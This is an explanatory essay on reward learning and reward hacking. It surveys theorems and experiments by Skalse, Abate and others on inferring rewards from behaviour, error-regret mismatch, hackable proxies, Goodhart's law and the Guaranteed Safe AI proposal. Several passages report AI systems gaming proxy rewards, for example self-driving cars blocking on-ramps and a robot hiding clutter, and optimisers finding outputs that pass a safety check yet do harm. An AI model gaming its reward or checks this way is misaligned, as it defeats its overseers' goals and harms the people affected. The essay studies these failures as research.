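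The learner sees the same data from both people, so it infers the same reward function for both. By the triangle inequality, that function is at least about 0.5 away from one of theirs. If the distance is measured with a discount rate of 0.95 instead, the same argument applies to the many reward functions that fit the data at 0.94. The theorem therefore rules out guaranteeing a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect where the agent goes, however small the error in the discount rate. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart.

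The same holds for the transition probabilities, because S'-redistribution under one set of probabilities changes the goal under another. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where pressing "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for all three moves, and another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. On a grid that isn't slippery, pressing "right" always moves the agent straight right, which earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

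These examples need strange reward functions. With Φ = 1,000, the shaped function gives 949 for getting through the kitchen door, −48 for each cleaning step and −1,000 for returning to the dock. If we knew that Φ never exceeded 10 in magnitude, the spurious reward could be at most 0.1 per step. A small error in the discount rate is therefore dangerous only if we can't rule out enormous rewards that almost cancel.

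### Near-indifferent people

A model of a person can be unsafe even if its predictions are always close to the person's actual behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that close predictions guarantee safety if and only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart under the model. No continuous behavioural model has this property, and both standard noisy models are continuous.

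A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, choosing between options worth 0.01 and 0, picks the first 50.25% of the time. If the values are swapped, they pick it 49.75% of the time. The two reward functions are exact opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but a shift of half a percentage point in behaviour changes which one is inferred. Even with a correct model, it would take about 160,000 observed choices to put a frequency of 50.25% two standard errors above one half.

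Excluding reward functions whose overall size is small does not help, because potential shaping can make a reward function large even when it expresses almost no preference between policies. Limiting the size of the canonical form would work better. If that size lies between two known positive bounds, then for both noisy models, reward functions that are far apart produce policies at least some minimum distance apart. The lower bound excludes people who are almost indifferent, and the upper bound excludes people whose mistakes are too rare to be informative.

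Skalse and Abate show that, for a general error, the noisy models keep the distance within ε if and only if the person always behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of their own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a very similar assumption, which allows people to be slightly mistaken about the objective as long as one nearby reward function explains their behaviour in every environment considered. For a wrong temperature, the paper bounds the person's suboptimality by a constant times the square of the relative error, so a 10% error contributes a factor of only 0.01. A wrong discount rate doesn't generally fit the paper's assumption.

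### People who change their minds

The standard models also assume exponential discounting, with weights γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows what can be inferred about such people from their behaviour.

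In their example, a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Under exponential discounting, the only kind that never produces such reversals, all three behave the same way.

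Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann-noisy version of each type for environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. They prove that naive or sophisticated behaviour determines the reward function up to an adapted form of potential shaping. This shaping has no simple formula, but one can compute it backwards from the final step. The exact ambiguity for resolute people is still unknown.

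The remaining ambiguity matters if an AI system is to plan without preference reversals. Suppose joining the gym gives a reward of 14, exercising gives −46 and going home from the gym gives −30, while the other rewards stay the same. A hyperbolic discounter still values joining and exercising at 14 − 23 + 10 = 1, and after joining still prefers going home by 1. Naive and sophisticated people would therefore behave exactly as before, including their mistakes. But with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, the value of joining and exercising falls from 8.9 under the original rewards to −3.1 under the new ones, so we can't tell from the person's behaviour whether a consistent planner should join.

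The general theorem covers all three types and nearly every environment of this kind. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step. So even a correct model of a hyperbolic discounter is not enough to infer which policies are optimal under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate did not test which type fits people best, and they left the effects of assuming the wrong discount function to later work.

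Outside knowledge can remove some of this ambiguity. Anyone who knew that going home is always worth 0 could reject the second set of gym rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result from van der Laan and colleagues that an observer can identify a reward function over states and actions exactly if they know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. The observer can't learn this from the behaviour itself.

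### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate results from IRL in the real world may be prohibitively difficult. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a person who almost matches the model can lead the learner to a very wrong reward, but in their proof the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

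Their positive theorem assumes that a single reward function fits the data best and that the policies are strongly log-concave. A policy is strongly log-concave if the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter bound on the error.

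When the model's discount rate is wrong, Hong and colleagues bound that divergence by a multiple of the error in the rate. The bound is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 2 and rates of 0.95 and 0.94, it allows a divergence of about 27. If the model predicts that a person will pick one of two actions 50% of the time and they pick it 60% of the time, the divergence is only 0.02.

The experiments were more encouraging. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and mixed it into a near-optimal model in increasing proportions. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the proportion increased, and there was no sign that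 a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

This doesn't contradict the theorems on discounting. The learner in these experiments had to find a single number, such as the position of the pad, so it could not add potential shaping to the reward. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward function, that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of error. The first objection is the most serious, because assuming a unique best fit rules out the ambiguity that their own proofs rely on.

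Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could soften their results. For instance, if only one transition can have a reward, the discount theorem no longer applies, but only because the discount rate then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. They also sketch a probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward function belongs to a set of likely functions with probability 1 − δ, and the learner chooses from that set whenever it can. A model that is robust on the set then gives a good result with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody has yet shown which realistic set of human goals would be narrow enough.

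In other simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

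*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging. In simulated grids with lava, the median regret from such errors was zero. The average regret is also provably zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one. The worst results came when the best option was missing from the person's set and each set also contained options that the other lacked. The robot could then take the person's choice for the worst one available and learn the opposite of the true reward.

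*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a learner can't infer both the reward function and the behavioural model from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. Someone who always cleans may be a rational person who likes cleaning, a perfectly irrational person who hates it, or a person with no preferences who cleans out of habit. All three explanations fit every observation, and observing the person in more environments doesn't help. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy the learner chooses could have at least half of the largest possible regret.

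Machine learning usually handles this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these degenerate explanations are among the simplest, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account also has to describe human biases. Their argument depends on which programming languages count as reasonable for measuring simplicity. If they are right, the learner needs what they call normative assumptions, such as a judgement about which actions are mistakes. People often agree on such judgements, which suggests they share these assumptions.

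*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour that may be arbitrarily suboptimal. Supervised learning needs examples where the reward is already known, so here too some of the information comes from outside the behaviour. The impossibility result therefore rules out IRL as the only source of information about a person's goals, but not IRL combined with other evidence.

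### Low training error, high regret

Even when the behavioural model is correct, the training data are limited. Developers usually check a learned reward function, or reward model, by its average error on data that resemble the training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), including Abate, Krueger and Skalse, examined this check in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low average error on the data distribution but a policy optimal for it has high regret.

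Their positive result is that a low enough error guarantees low regret when the data covers every action in every state. If the true rewards are scaled to a range of 1 and every state-action pair makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε means that the errors on all pairs add up to at most ε/p. No policy's discounted visit count for a pair exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so optimising the learned reward loses at most ε/(p(1 − γ)). With 1,000 states, ten actions, evenly spread data and γ = 0.9, this bound is 100,000ε. Returns span at most 10, so for the bound to be 1% of that range, the average error must be one in a million.

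The negative result is that, for any fixed level of error ε, some data distributions allow a reward model to have an average error below ε even though a bad policy is optimal for it. If the bad policy's state-action pairs make up less than a share ε of the data, a reward model can give those pairs the maximum reward and be exactly right everywhere else. Such data can be ordinary, since demonstrations by competent people seldom include the steps of a disastrous plan.

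Developers of language models commonly add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist under this kind of regularisation. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the reference model, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R̂/λ), where R̂ is the learned reward. Suppose λ = 0.1, a harmful answer has a reference probability of one in a billion, and all other answers have a learned reward of 0. If the reward model wrongly gives the harmful answer a reward of 2.53, the optimised model produces it about 99% of the time. On data drawn from the reference model, this mistake adds about 2.5 billionths to the average error.

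The penalty would still keep the harmful answer's probability below 0.003% if the learned reward could not exceed 1. A larger λ also helps, but it holds back useful changes.

Much of this also applies to learning from human feedback, because a language model can phrase a harmful answer in so many ways that most will never appear in the training comparisons. The theorems show that a reward model can have low error and still make dangerous mistakes, but not how often training produces such models. Optimisation makes these mistakes more likely to matter, since it favours answers that the reward model overrates. A test set drawn from the original data will mostly miss these mistakes, so developers also need people to judge answers from the optimised model.

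## Optimising an imperfect reward, and proposals for doing it safely

A system that optimises an imperfect learned reward function pursues a proxy reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this could make the system's behaviour worse. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π' raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π'). Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

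### A robot with three rooms

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the total value of the rooms it cleans. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), but the kitchen is truly worth more (3 against 2.5), so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the kitchen were truly worth 2 instead, no such reversal would exist, because any two rooms would be worth more than any one.

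Leaving a room out of the proxy can also be harmless. If every room is truly worth 1, a proxy of (1, 1, 0) never reverses the true ranking. But a proxy of (1, 0, 0) ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, even though those two rooms are worth twice as much as the attic.

The harmless cases depend on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. They can fail if the robot chooses at random whether to clean. With true values of (1, 1.5, 2) and proxy values of (1, 1, 1), always cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, nine times in ten, earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.8 under the true reward. Switching from this kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

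### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem covers all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they order all stationary policies identically. A useful proxy can therefore differ from the true reward function only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

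The proof is easiest for policies with memory. Some policy must be best under both reward functions, because otherwise switching from one function's best policy to the other's would raise one return and lower the other. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both. The robot can then toss a biased coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise in a straight line from their minimum to their maximum.

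Another policy might have the same return as the mixture with λ = 0.4 under the first reward function and the mixture with λ = 0.6 under the second. The mixture with λ = 0.5 would then be better than this policy under the first function and worse under the second, so the pair would be hackable. In an unhackable pair, the two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so both functions rank policies by the same value of λ.

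A stationary policy can't toss a coin once and remember the result. In a hallway, a robot that tosses once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" reaches one of the ends, while a robot that tosses again at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore needed a separate proof for stationary policies, which uses visit counts. The policies that give every action some positive probability fill a region of visit counts where a small enough step in any direction stays inside the region. Both returns are linear in the visit counts, so unless they increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

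This argument works in any such region, however small, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that almost always choose the same action in each state.

However, if a finite set of policies contains at least two with different visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable on the set but orders it differently. Gradually changing the reward function until it is about to reverse a ranking produces such a proxy. At that point, the new function ties two policies that the original ranked differently, but it reverses none of the original's rankings. In the three-room example, raising the kitchen's value from 2 to 3 reverses its ranking against the attic and bedroom together, and at 2.5 they tie. This result is of limited use in machine learning because most training methods adjust probabilities continuously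 and so don't stay within a finite set.

Skalse and colleagues also define simplification, a special case in which the proxy may turn strict preferences into ties but must keep every existing tie. If the robot makes no random choices, (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2). The proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification of (1, 1, 1), because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen. Even on finite sets, some reward functions have no non-trivial simplification because they have too many ties to preserve at once.

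### Hackable does not mean hacked

The definition treats the two reward functions alike, although training optimises only one of them. A policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty makes a dishwashing reward hackable, even though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. The definition is also strict, because one pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find them.

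The three-room robot shows that a hackable proxy may do no harm. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is hackable when the true values are (1, 1.5, 3), but a robot that fully optimises it will clean all three rooms, which is also the best outcome under the true values. The proxy does harm only if something stops the robot from cleaning every room, for instance if it only has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms.

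Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. They recommend training a policy on such rewards in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. The advice is sensible, but the theorem only weakly supports it, because a test that nearly every proxy fails can't separate good proxies from bad ones. They acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, and suggest versions that ignore small losses or weight each reversal by how likely training is to find it.

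In everyday use, "reward hacking" describes something a system has done. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including cases where a system satisfied the letter of its task but not the intent. It illustrates the problem with a home robot whose goal is to minimise visible clutter, and which hides things in the wrong cabinets. In the formal sense, that reward is hackable before the robot does anything, and remains so even if the robot tidies up properly.

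### Hacking relative to a starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking closer to the everyday one. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

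In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely while everyone else waited. The true return fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Optimisation also lowered the true return in the other four environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, one of which involved a language model trained on a learned reward.

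They also proved a lower bound on the true gain over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here r is the correlation, and each gain is the change in average reward per step, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.125 if χ² is 2.25. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out hacking.

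The bound is a reason to penalise changes in visit counts, but developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities. Small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in visit counts over many steps. In a diabetes simulation whose proxy rewards saving money, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Training with the usual penalty gave a true return of −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600. Training with a χ² penalty on visit counts gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward.

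For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and χ² did only slightly better than the usual KL divergence (16.94 against 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy). All these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true return, but developers normally can't observe the true return. Under the definition, a policy that does better than the base policy also doesn't count as hacking, even if both are poor.

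Another approach is to correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the proxy and ask which is better, a history from this policy or one from a reference policy. They learn a correction to add to the proxy, retrain, and repeat. The method changes the proxy as little as possible where the proxy already ranks the histories correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the worse history's reward over raising the better one's. On four benchmarks, it matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons tested, although the human preferences were simulated.

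Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, and also by that of Skalse and colleagues when only the trained and reference policies are compared. The proof assumes that the preferences contain no errors and cover every pair of histories the two policies can produce. The experiments used noisy preferences, and in the diabetes simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

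### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, including Skalse, 2023) explains why the true return often rises at first and then falls as a system optimises a proxy. The visit counts of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners belong to policies that make no random choices. A reward function corresponds to a direction in which return increases steadily.

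Suppose a robot divides its time between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the bedroom and idling. The true rewards per step are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The polytope is a triangle with one corner for each activity. With an even split, the true and proxy returns are both 1 per step. The fastest way to raise the proxy return from there is to replace idling with bedroom time and leave kitchen time at one third. When idling reaches zero, the true return has risen to 1.33 and the proxy return to 1.67. The path has now reached an edge of the triangle, and the proxy return can increase further only if bedroom time replaces kitchen time. This lowers the true return, which is back to 1 when the robot cleans only the bedroom and the proxy return reaches 2.

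The first stretch of such a path always raises the true return if it starts inside the polytope and the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The path then bends at each new face it meets, and a bend may turn it in a direction that lowers the true return. Karwowski and colleagues also proved that, on the path of steepest ascent, the proxy return rises more slowly after each bend, which makes a fall in true return more likely as optimisation continues.

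They tested this in grid worlds, including some with a cliff, and in randomly generated environments and branching trees. They blended pairs of random reward functions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. To vary the optimisation pressure, they used maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann-rational policies with different amounts of noise. The pressure is e^(−α), where α is the entropy weight or the Boltzmann noise level, so it runs from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for full optimisation. The true return peaked before full optimisation in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure includes drops of any size and depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't indicate how often the problem occurs in practice.

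The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, after removing differences that don't affect the policy ordering. If a step through the polytope makes an angle φ with the proxy, it could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true reward, so it can lower the true return only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is to stop as soon as the gain in proxy return per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its highest possible value.

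In the triangle, the angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees, and sin 60° is about 0.87. Along the edge, the proxy return rises at half the highest possible rate, which is below 0.87, so the rule stops the robot when it reaches the edge, with a true return of 1.33. If the developer knew the angle was less than 30 degrees, the rule would let the robot continue.

In the experiments, this rule prevented every drop, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as the reward could start to fall under any reward function within the angle θ. If the proxy in the triangle were correct, the robot would earn 1.67 instead of 2. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

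A trustworthy θ is also hard to obtain. If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the rule may do no better than unrestricted optimisation. The angle is a version of a STARC distance, so Skalse and Abate's theorem on discounting applies to it. Under that theorem, a learner with even a slightly wrong discount rate can't guarantee an angle below 60 degrees without further assumptions about the reward.

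### From a learned reward to a checked specification

Skalse and Abate co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with David Dalrymple and others. The paper proposes getting safety guarantees from three components instead of a learned reward. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce an auditable proof that an output meets the specification according to the world model. If it can't, the system doesn't act on that output.

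A learned reward function must correctly rank any outcomes that optimisation might reach, while a specification only has to exclude the unacceptable ones and can be stricter than necessary. For a delivery drone, it might require that the probability of hitting a person stays below one in a billion per flight. The operator could still use a learned reward to choose among the flights that meet this requirement, and a mistake in that reward would then waste time or money but not make the flight unsafe. However, the proof is only as reliable as the world model and the specification.

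In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model soon. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, the leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell.

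Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem to the world model, which someone still has to show is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a neural network with a few billion parameters, small by current standards, is far too large for verification tools.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answers such critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, saying that the world model has to be sound but not exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a safety proof. A monitor can compare the model with incoming data and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two don't match. The verifier then only needs to show that the backup could still recover the situation a couple of steps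 from now, which is much easier than proving that the main system is safe indefinitely.

Others reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Agustín Martinez Suñe notes that a specification can limit the probability of harm without requiring a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that advocates want to prove narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens. Proving this is far more feasible than simulating a body, but it provides no protection against other pathogens. The monitor is similarly limited, because it helps only if the mismatch becomes visible while the backup can still recover.

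Writing the specification is hardest where the harm depends on human minds. Dickson's example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Some critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough specification. Ammann answers that the approach doesn't try to capture human preferences as a whole, only which situations a system must avoid in a particular setting. People can inspect and correct an explicit specification, and narrow AI tools can search it for gaps. This is persuasive for aircraft or railways, where engineers already use such methods, but much less so for a general-purpose chatbot. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. A gap in a specification can also cause the same problem as an error in a reward, because a capable optimiser may find outputs that pass the check and still do harm.

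Another commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the proposal, calls it "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. By early 2025, ARIA, a British government research agency, was helping to fund many projects that could provide one.
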